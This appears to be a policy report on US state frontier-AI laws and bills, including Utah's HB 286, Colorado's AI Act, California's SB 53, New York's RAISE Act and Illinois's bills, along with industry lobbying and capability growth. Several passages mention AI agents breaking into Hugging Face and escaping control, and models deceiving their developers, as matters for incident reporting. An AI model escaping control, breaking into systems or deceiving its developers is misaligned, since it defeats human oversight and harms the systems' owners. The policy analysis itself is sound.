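| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

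### Was HB 286 technically sound?

The differences in the first two rows are improvements. Under HB 286, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had no duty to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents' escape looks like a loss of control that shows increased catastrophic risk. HB 286's exception for safety tests would not have helped OpenAI, because it applies only to deception. The bill would have taken effect on May 6, 2026, about two months before the break-in.

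HB 286 would have covered many of the near misses that the enacted laws leave out, though a company could still have disputed whether the risk had "materially increased", a term the bill doesn't define.

The child protection plan requirement is weaker on coverage because it depends on the developer's training compute and revenue, which have little to do with whether a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old. A start-up with a million teenage users would have had no duties if it rented its model from another company or trained a smaller one. The requirement is also hard to apply consistently. A "child safety incident" occurs when a chatbot does something that would count as intentionally or recklessly harming a minor if a person did it. Courts have long experience of judging whether a person was reckless, but a company would have had to apply that idea to software and decide within 15 days whether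 a child's distress was "severe."

Outsiders would have had trouble verifying compliance, since the bill required neither an audit nor a public list of the companies it covered. The committee's version created a fund for the attorney general to pay technical advisers and expert witnesses. This is sensible for a state with few specialists of its own, but the bill put no money in the fund. Without a later appropriation, its main income would have been penalties and settlements from cases the attorney general had already concluded.

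The bill also has minor drafting errors. One section is headed "Transfer of frontier developer obligations" but contains nothing about transfers, probably because somebody deleted a clause and left the heading. The ban on misleading statements covers all frontier developers, while the fines apply only to large ones. The California and New York laws have the same gap. As for durability, HB 286 uses the same fixed compute threshold as the enacted laws. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would have sent the legislature recommended changes every year from November 2027, but could not have changed the threshold on its own.

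HB 286 is about as sound as the three enacted laws, and better on incident reporting. That shows a part-time legislature can consider a good frontier AI bill if it borrows one and gets outside help. The bill is much weaker evidence that Utah's legislators and staff could have written one themselves. It never reached a floor vote or the second chamber, so it received less scrutiny than the laws it resembles.

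### How the bill died

A House committee recommended the bill on January 27 by eight votes to none, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not interfere with how companies develop their models.

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gives no reasons. Axios' *Scoop* reported that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. A source familiar with the conversations said that the officials proposed no changes and that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy them.

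The House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, but accounts differ on when. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle it a few days after the memo. PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, dates the move to February 5, a week before the memo. If the earlier date is right, the memo can't have caused the delay, though the White House's private conversations with Fiefia might have. The bill was still on hold when the session ended on March 6.

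Utah's leaders gave their own reasons for dropping the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he worried about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). But the committee's version gave the federal government no instructions, excluded its lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk, and let the state adjust its reporting rules if equivalent federal ones appeared.

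Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, made a better argument when he told the Deseret News (2026) that Utah had previously regulated particular uses of AI, while HB 286 would shape a technology with many uses. Fiefia could reply that companies would still choose their own safety measures, but the bill covered the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. Whether a state should regulate those things is a political question that a better definition of training compute would not have settled.

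None of these objections identified a technical error in the bill, so its defeat was political. It is less certain that the White House was decisive. Fiefia had another bill, HB 438, which restricted what chatbots may say to minors and had the support of House leaders. PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026) shows that the bill passed the House 68 to 1, then failed 12 to 15 in the Senate on the day before the session ended, after senators had replaced its text that same day. Since the Senate rejected a popular child-safety bill, it might well have stopped HB 286 even without the memo.

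Utah's legislature could still pass detailed AI rules when its leaders agreed on them. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) lists seven versions of HB 276, a bill on AI-generated intimate images, between its introduction in January and the final text in March. The governor signed the bill on March 24. A short session therefore leaves some time for revision, at least for a bill without powerful opponents.

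### The executive order against state AI laws

The memo followed an executive order against state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to rely on lawsuits and federal funding. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome." It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws.

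The order exempts some subjects from federal preemption, including child safety and data centers. The White House could therefore have asked Utah to remove everything except the child protection plan, but it opposed the entire bill. It used neither of the order's tools, since the task force had no law to sue over and the memo did not mention grants. This kind of pressure probably works best on legislators from the president's own party. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* describes a similar conflict between Florida Republicans, in which House Speaker Daniel Perez preferred to leave AI to federal regulators and Governor Ron DeSantis wanted state rules.

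State legislators nevertheless kept passing AI laws. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states that hadn't were still in session.

If fear of losing grants had held states back, those with the most broadband funding should have been the least likely to pass AI laws, but the evidence for this depends on how California is counted. It had not yet enacted an AI law that year but was likely to. When California is counted among the states without a new law, those states average $921 million in broadband funding, compared with $742 million for states with one. When California is counted among the states with a law, the averages are $780 million for states without one and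 $874 million for states with one. The party in power also made little difference. Where one party held the governorship and both chambers, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic ones had passed an AI law.

The effect on subject matter is easier to see. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, passed laws on companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners. Babwah Brennen thinks the exemption for child safety may have encouraged these laws, though he expected chatbots to get a lot of attention anyway.

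### Colorado's two AI laws

Trump's order named only one state, Colorado. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, governs automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home, a place at school or medical treatment. The Act does not regulate frontier models, but it is evidence of how a hybrid legislature handled a complicated AI law.

The idea for Colorado's AI bill came partly from outside the state. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the bill to a group of about 30 state lawmakers that the think tank Future of Privacy Forum had organized. The legislature passed it on the last day of the 2024 session, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", objecting to its "complex compliance regime", and asked legislators to improve it significantly before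 it took effect in 2026.

Colorado legislators tried to amend the state's AI Act, SB 24-205, in the regular session of 2025 and failed. In August, Governor Polis called a special session, partly to deal with the law. Several competing bills died, and legislators agreed only to move the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (Akin, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025). In October, Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in mid-March 2026. The legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim," according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

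Before Colorado scaled back its AI law, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the original version. xAI claimed that the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

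Within two weeks, the replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced (May 1), passed (May 12) and signed by the governor (May 14), according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" a consequential decision |
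| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Yes | No |
| Notice to the person affected | Before and after the decision | Yes, with more emphasis on unfavorable decisions |
| Challenging an unfavorable decision | Appeal | Human review, set out in more detail |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Required on some subjects |
| Responsibility for harm | Each company can be liable for all of it | Divided according to fault |

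### Incapacity, correction or surrender?

Legislators had plenty of advice, but businesses and civil rights advocates had not agreed on how much work companies should have to do to prevent discrimination. An industry letter of May 2024, AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), complained that most of its signatories' concerns remained unaddressed, which means that legislators had heard those concerns before they voted. The legislature passed a complicated law on the last day of a session, failed twice to repair it, and finally adopted a text that the governor's group had written. This record suggests that it was out of its depth, and more technical staff might have produced clearer options, but legislators would still have had to decide how much work to require of companies.

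The sponsors describe the new law as a successful correction. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Some of the changes support this view. A company that develops a hiring tool is now responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to by contract, which is fairer than making it answer for whatever an employer does with the tool. The new law also explicitly exempts clerical and low-stakes uses.

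The central definition improved less, because "materially influence" is hardly more precise than "substantial factor". The legislature suggested that the attorney general clarify the new term with examples and objective indicators. Shook, Hardy & Bacon also points out that health care organizations must disclose their use of "advanced technologies", which the law doesn't define.

EPIC, a privacy group, emphasizes that Colorado's legislature removed the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk programs and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general. These provisions were not drafting errors. Impact assessments were probably the best way for outsiders to find out whether a company's hiring software rejected qualified applicants because of their race. Removing them simplified the law but made compliance much harder to verify.

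The working group published its proposal before xAI sued, so fear of the lawsuit cannot explain it. That fear could still explain why legislators adopted the proposal so quickly and with so few changes, since the court had blocked the old law four days before they introduced the new one. Trump's order more plausibly influenced the proposal, because it came while the group was working. But Polis and industry groups had wanted a narrower law since 2024, well before any federal threat.

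Colorado's revision is probably best described as correcting some details while retreating from the main duties. Legislators took two years to make it, and the original law never took effect. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks many businesses had already adopted procedures that they no longer need. California avoided this problem because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for expert advice before a new bill became law. Colorado's Governor Polis signed the original law first and set up his working group 17 months later.

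A frontier AI law would be easier for a hybrid legislature in one respect, because it would affect fewer local organizations. Colorado's law affected thousands of local employers, landlords and hospitals, who could complain to their own representatives. Very few companies train frontier models, and hardly any are in Colorado.

### Texas and Connecticut

Texas passed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act in 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe it as a transparency and accountability law, more basic than broad laws like the European Union's. The act also created a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Utah already had one. Texas has a large legislative staff, but its legislature's next regular session after 2025 is in 2027. If the law had turned out as badly as Colorado's, the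 legislature could have fixed it before then only in a special session.

Connecticut, another state with a hybrid legislature, has gone furthest towards a frontier AI law. In May 2026 Governor Ned Lamont signed a 39-section act whose subjects include chatbots, hiring software and children's use of social media. Lamont wrote it with the attorney general and Senator James Maroney, who had led the multistate working group on AI policy (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026).

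Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. Large frontier developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company, but the act doesn't require safety frameworks, incident reports or audits of frontier models.

Even this short section contains technical mistakes. Its definition of catastrophic risk depends on what a "frontier model" might do, but the act never defines "frontier model." A court could probably work out the meaning from the definition of "frontier developer." The definition of a cyberattack is a bigger problem because it requires both unauthorized access and damage to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. Under this definition, a model that broke into a bank and copied its customers' records, without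 changing or blocking anything, would not have carried out a cyberattack. Security specialists normally treat confidentiality as equally important, and could have spotted the omission quickly.

Connecticut also left out a category of catastrophic risk that California included, a model evading the control of its developer or user. An employee who warned that a model could escape might therefore have to show that it would then help someone make a weapon, or would itself carry out a cyberattack or serious crime. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every minute. The attorney general's power to seek a court order is a more serious deterrent.

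Connecticut did more to build expertise for future laws. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a new AI working group that must report by February 2027, and a provision that lets legislative leaders request advisers from the state's academy of science and engineering. The act also creates a pilot program in which up to five outside organizations check whether companies comply with state AI and privacy laws. That could give Connecticut some experience with audits before it decides whether to require them of frontier developers.

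Money may be a problem. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) records that the consumer protection commissioner said an earlier draft of the bill would need resources that weren't in the governor's budget. The commissioner's department now has to run the pilot program.

No part-time legislature appears to have enacted a frontier AI law by December 2026. Babwah Brennen counted none by July 1, when most states had finished their sessions. He named Massachusetts, California and New Jersey as still considering major proposals on frontier models or chatbots, and none of the three has a part-time legislature.

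## How AI companies shape state bills

AI companies lobbied on all three enacted frontier laws, as did trade groups, investors and safety advocates. "Lobbying" covers activities as different as sending a legislator a draft and paying for attack ads, which leave different kinds of evidence. The best-documented cases come from California, New York and Illinois, so any conclusions drawn from them about part-time legislatures are partly inference.

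### Channels of influence

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes or changing minds. They provide free research, drafting and political intelligence so that those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do.

In this theory, a legislator has limited effort to divide among issues. Suppose, for example, that a sponsor in a small legislature can spend 10 hours on an AI bill and a company's lawyers contribute another 20. The bill then gets three times as much work. In an office that could spend 200 hours on the bill, the same help adds only a tenth. Free help should therefore matter most where legislators have few staff, which fits the evidence on ALEC's model bills. Even a sincere legislator may end up working mainly on bills that someone else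 has paid to develop.

The theory applies to safety advocates too. According to the California Assembly Privacy Committee (2025), SB 53's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The Secure AI Project also backed the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Advocates have usually been involved in frontier AI bills from the first draft, while companies have mostly tried to change the text later.

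| Channel | What would show it at work | Evidence on frontier AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| Text and expertise | A company's draft that matches the bill, or a sponsor who says where the bill came from | An Illinois sponsor credited OpenAI with a bill |
| Testimony | An amendment that answers a witness's point soon after a hearing | Weak: Illinois kept its audits despite trade groups' objections |
| Pressure on governors | A specific request, then a matching change by the governor | Strong in New York |
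| Campaign money | Officials who change position after a donation or an attack, when similar officials do not | Suggestive timing only |
| Threats to leave | A stated plan to move or withdraw, then a concession | Warnings about lost growth |

Campaign money is the hardest of these to assess, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. A threat to leave should be easier to document, but companies can make the point indirectly. In an August letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the environmental law that made it much harder to build housing in California. OpenAI argued that the state could go from leading in AI to lagging behind, but did not say that it would move.

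Moving its headquarters wouldn't free a developer from New York's law, since it would still have to file with the state before deploying a frontier model there. But governors also care about jobs and tax revenue. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were particularly sensitive to the risk of losing AI business because of strict laws. A state with no frontier developers has less AI business to lose, although it may be hoping for a data center.

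### Late changes to SB 53

When Senator Scott Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, he called the text "a working draft" and invited feedback, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations said they would oppose it unless he amended it.

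The Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill by adding independent audits. In its August letter, OpenAI then asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would have let it meet California's requirements without doing anything new.

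The bill changed most in the last weeks of the session. It came out of committee on August 29 with one amendment that weakened it, and by September 5 it had dozens more deletions and additions, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A California Legislature analysis shows that the changes removed the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Some events, including the theft of a model's weights, now counted as incidents only if they resulted in harm. The bill let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models instead of requiring them to publish their assessments. It also allowed false statements about risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

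The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier version had covered employees, independent contractors and other outside collaborators, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover contractors either, and it protects only reports of lawbreaking, not of dangers that are still legal. A freelance tester who discovered that a model could help someone make a weapon would have no protection under either law.

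It isn't known who asked for that change. In letters to committees, opponents of the bill had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, so they had a motive. Wiener's communications director said the final amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his staff declined to name the people involved. Officials refused to release his correspondence with the industry, citing an exemption in the state's open records law.

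Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that another amendment, which allowed less detailed disclosure, was made partly at the technology industry's request. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and endorsed it days before it passed, while the main trade groups remained opposed.

Legislators had little time to study the amended bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that a committee approved it on September 11, the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the day after that. Assembly members had known the bill's outline since July, but they voted only a week after the September 5 amendments. Even a full-time legislature can be rushed when the details change.

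### New York's rewrite

The RAISE Act passed New York's legislature in June 2025. Legislators received 79 letters about it, and 73 were supportive, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The lobbying then moved to Governor Kathy Hochul. New York governors can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes the legislature agrees to pass after the governor signs. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, two industry groups that had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, pressed Hochul to reject it, as Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network.

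On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors a version of the RAISE Act that crossed out all of their text and replaced it with SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* compares the two texts, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* describes what the legislators won back over the next ten days.

| Provision | Legislature, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final agreement |
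|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | As Hochul proposed |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Models distilled from larger ones | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
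| What triggers a report | Evidence of an increased risk of harm | An incident that has definitely happened | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened |
| Risks in the safety framework | Must reasonably reduce them | Describe how the developer "approaches" them | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

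The legislators also got a new state office to oversee the law. But they lost a provision that Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, had written to avoid California's mistake. It required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one had been hurt. Gounardes said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and "we could not get them to see our point of view."

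New York's reporting duty now covers theft and loss of control only after harm has occurred. A developer must still report some cases in which a model deceives it, even if nobody gets hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press went slightly too far in concluding that the whole duty applies only after harm.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that companies had been urging New York to mirror SB 53 more closely. Hochul proposed doing so, which is good evidence that pressure on the governor worked. Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors, although lobbyists have some reason to exaggerate their influence. Newsom's spokesperson said it was false to suggest that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

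The case that money changed Hochul's mind is weaker. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and the industry group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her while she was considering it. But Assembly Member Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, also co-hosted a fundraiser for her, which raised nearly $250,000. In the week of her proposal, an industry super PAC released an attack ad against Bores. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot coordinate with candidates.) One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

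Her proposal also seems to have gone further than some of the industry wanted. A Tech:NYC representative had said publicly that the bill should be more like California's, but Lapowsky's sources said that in negotiations the group preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording. With ten days left, the governor might have found that copying a law another Democratic governor had already signed was the easiest way to avoid a fight.

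### OpenAI's two positions in Illinois

Illinois had two competing frontier bills in early 2026. OpenAI testified in support of one of them, SB 3444, which its sponsor called "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. A company's role in a state AI bill is rarely acknowledged so openly.

SB 3444 would have shielded a frontier model's developer from liability if the model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had a public safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted two law professors who thought this was far too generous. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Under SB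 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless would have been protected even if somebody used its model to build a biological weapon.

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported SB 3261, which later became SB 315. An OpenAI spokesperson initially defended SB 3444's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. But in mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the shield for an endorsement.

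This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the bill's most important benefit to developers, and a company that testifies for a bill can easily name a provision it dislikes. Still, OpenAI acted on its new position by endorsing SB 315, including the annual third-party audits, apparently the first time it had supported such audits in a state bill.

Some trade groups allied with the two companies disagreed with them about the bill. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, quoted by the law firm Akerman, objected that Illinois had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for the audits. It suggested studying the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. TechNet, a group of technology executives, raised similar concerns. On the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress asked members to oppose the bill. The House passed it 110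 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

The objection about standards was self-interested but correct, since auditors still lack agreed tests for catastrophic risk. Legislators went ahead anyway, giving an auditing industry about a year and a half to develop. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to address part of the problem by setting criteria for independent AI verifiers and requiring a state registry of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, argued that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

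### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's support for state laws is fairly new. In March 2025, when state legislatures had 741 AI bills pending, it asked the federal government to preempt them and offer companies a voluntary framework, Fortune (2025) reported. Congress didn't act. By May 2026, Lehane was describing a different plan, "reverse federalism", to Politico. Several large states would pass matching laws, which would together act as a national standard because every frontier developer does business in those states.

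Lehane modeled his approach on data privacy, where Congress never passed a general law and technology lobbyists worked to get nearly identical laws through statehouses across the country. With California and New York done, he expected Illinois to provide the third and final template for other Democratic states. Republican states might prefer versions with more emphasis on protecting children.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presents OpenAI's case for states to agree on three elements: a public safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that a patchwork of laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and would use up money that developers, especially small ones, could spend on safety. He also thinks states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more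 resources and can see classified information.

The argument about small companies doesn't fit these laws, which put nearly all the work on large frontier developers. The argument about expertise is better, because checking whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon requires secret knowledge that no state legislature or agency has, and a part-time legislature is even less likely to acquire it. But the states' laws don't require legislatures or agencies to run such tests.

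OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode over his work on SB 53. He told Politico that the company had consistently worked to weaken both that law and SB 1047, and had then got New York's law weakened to match. Privacy advocates make a similar complaint about Lehane's model, because the matching privacy laws prevented people from suing companies that broke them. One of Lapowsky's sources worried that SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling.

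Lapowsky raised another objection that is specific to frontier AI. A copied frontier law mostly repeats duties that the same few companies already have in California, whereas a copied privacy law gives a state's residents new rights. The main effect of copying a frontier law is therefore to let a second attorney general punish violations. That helps if California's attorney general is slow to act or a court blocks California's law, but it is a modest benefit for the time a legislature spends on the bill.

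Illinois is the best evidence against the critics. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for the California and New York text, which doesn't require audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised. Lehane's list of essential elements now includes the audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that each stronger state law also raises the minimum that safety advocates will accept in a federal one. On this view, the matching standard can rise as long as a large state goes first.

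But Lehane also warned against "policy creep", and it is uncertain how OpenAI would respond to a state that wanted to go beyond his three elements. A bill to restore Gounardes's rule on stolen weights would be a good test. It would make one state's law differ from the others, but it would improve that law and cost companies almost nothing unless someone stole their weights.

### Money on both sides

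The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors. Public First, a rival network that supports tighter regulation, followed a few months later. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

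AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by August 2026, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Later figures for the general election come from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Some of the amounts below overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Date | Who | Amount | Purpose | Reported by |
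|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | American Innovators Network | Over $300,000 | Opposing AI regulation in New York | Lapowsky |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $200,000 | Lobbying on SB 53 | San Francisco Public Press |
| By early 2026 | Meta | $65 million | Two super PACs, mostly for California candidates | San Francisco Public Press |
| By May 2026 | Super PACs backed by Meta and Google | $10.7 million | Ten races for the California legislature | Politico |
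| By May 2026 | Public First's nonprofit | $500,000 | A super PAC opposing a rival of Scott Wiener's | Transformer |
| 2026 primaries | Leading the Future and Public First | $50.7 million | Races for Congress | Sledge |
| By October 26, 2026 | Leading the Future | $7.4 million | General election races | Bot Mutiny |

The $10.7 million averages more than $1 million for each California seat, which is a lot for a state legislative race. Most of the other election money went to congressional races, so its effect on state bills is indirect, but it could still matter because state legislators often hope to win higher office. Wiener and Bores, who sponsored the California and New York laws, both ran for Congress in 2026, and AI money was spent in both races. The advocates' donation funded opposition to one of Wiener's opponents. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores,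 who lost the June primary.

An ambitious legislator might conclude that sponsoring an AI bill is politically dangerous, although nobody has yet shown that any legislator dropped one for this reason. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in late May, during the campaign against Bores, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which made it an easy vote. A better test will be how many legislators with plans for higher office sponsor bills in 2027 that the major developers oppose.

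The super PACs had a disappointing year. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed in November lost. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Bores said the spending against him had helped draw attention to AI as an issue.

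### Does industry drafting make rules technically worse?

Critics say that AI companies "water down" state bills. This can make a law weaker without making it less technically sound. New York's lower fines, for example, made its law less of a deterrent but didn't make any definition less clear.

Some changes that suited companies also fixed real problems. In the clearest example from the three episodes, New York dropped its cost test, which falling computing prices would have made obsolete, though this seems to have been a side effect of copying California's text. The good-faith exception in SB 53 also has a reasonable purpose. A developer might honestly report that a model can't help make a weapon, and then a user might find a way nobody had thought of. If such mistakes were punishable, companies would publish as little as possible about risk.

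Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections simply reduced companies' duties and corrected no technical error. It also made compliance harder to verify, because fewer of the people who know that a company has broken a promise can safely report it.

The change to the rule on stolen weights did the most technical damage. A company can usually confirm from its own records that someone has copied a model's weights. Finding out whether the theft resulted in a death might take years, and proving it might be impossible if the thief used the model in secret. The amendment therefore made reporting depend on a fact that companies often can't check, and delayed the report until the state could no longer prevent the harm. California's legislature has kept the correspondence private, so nobody outside the negotiations can say whether a company wrote the change, asked for it or merely welcomed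 it.

SB 3444 shows that a company-backed bill can be precise and still be bad policy. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing, according to PPC Land. In most frontier bills, such a broad definition puts duties on more companies, but in SB 3444 it would also have made more of them eligible for the liability shield. A committee lawyer who checked only whether the definition was clear and covered the right models would have missed the main problem.

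In these cases, industry involvement mostly coincided with weaker duties. The weaker duty on stolen weights was also a worse rule, but the cases don't support the general claim that industry involvement makes rules technically worse. Companies also sometimes point out real defects, as the trade groups did with the missing audit standards. For each proposed change, a legislature can ask what error it corrects and whether that error could be corrected without reducing the duty.

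Small legislatures may struggle to answer that without help, and rival companies can provide some. Anthropic knew the technology as well as OpenAI did and had its own reasons to attack SB 3444, so Illinois legislators heard the case against the shield from inside the industry. OpenAI disowned the provision about a month later. Anthropic's opposition probably wasn't the only cause, since law professors and safety groups had also condemned the bill and Wired had brought it national attention.

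Rivalry between AI companies is less useful to legislators when the companies' interests coincide. No frontier developer gains much from telling a legislature that its incident definition is too narrow, because a broader one would give all of them more to report. Rivalry also helps only if a competitor notices the bill in time. National reporters and lobbyists for two AI companies followed Illinois's bills for months, but a committee in a 45-day session might vote before anyone outside the state had read the text. The committee's chair could partly compensate by sending each company's proposed wording to its competitors and a safety group and asking what they would change.

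## How state AI rules are kept up to date

METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, also measures how quickly AI models improve. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task a model can complete half the time. That length is the model's "time horizon." In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the growth between two legislative sessions would be:

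growth = 2^(months between sessions ÷ months per doubling)

The table also uses METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, which covered 2019 to 2025.

| Months per doubling | Sessions one year apart | Sessions two years apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2^3.33, or about 10 times | 2^6.67, or about 100 times |
| 7 | 2^1.71, or about 3 times | 2^3.43, or about 11 times |

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's tests. At the faster rate, that limit would rise to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the next yearly session. If the legislature meets every other year, the limit would rise to about 2,700 hours, more than a working year, by its next session.

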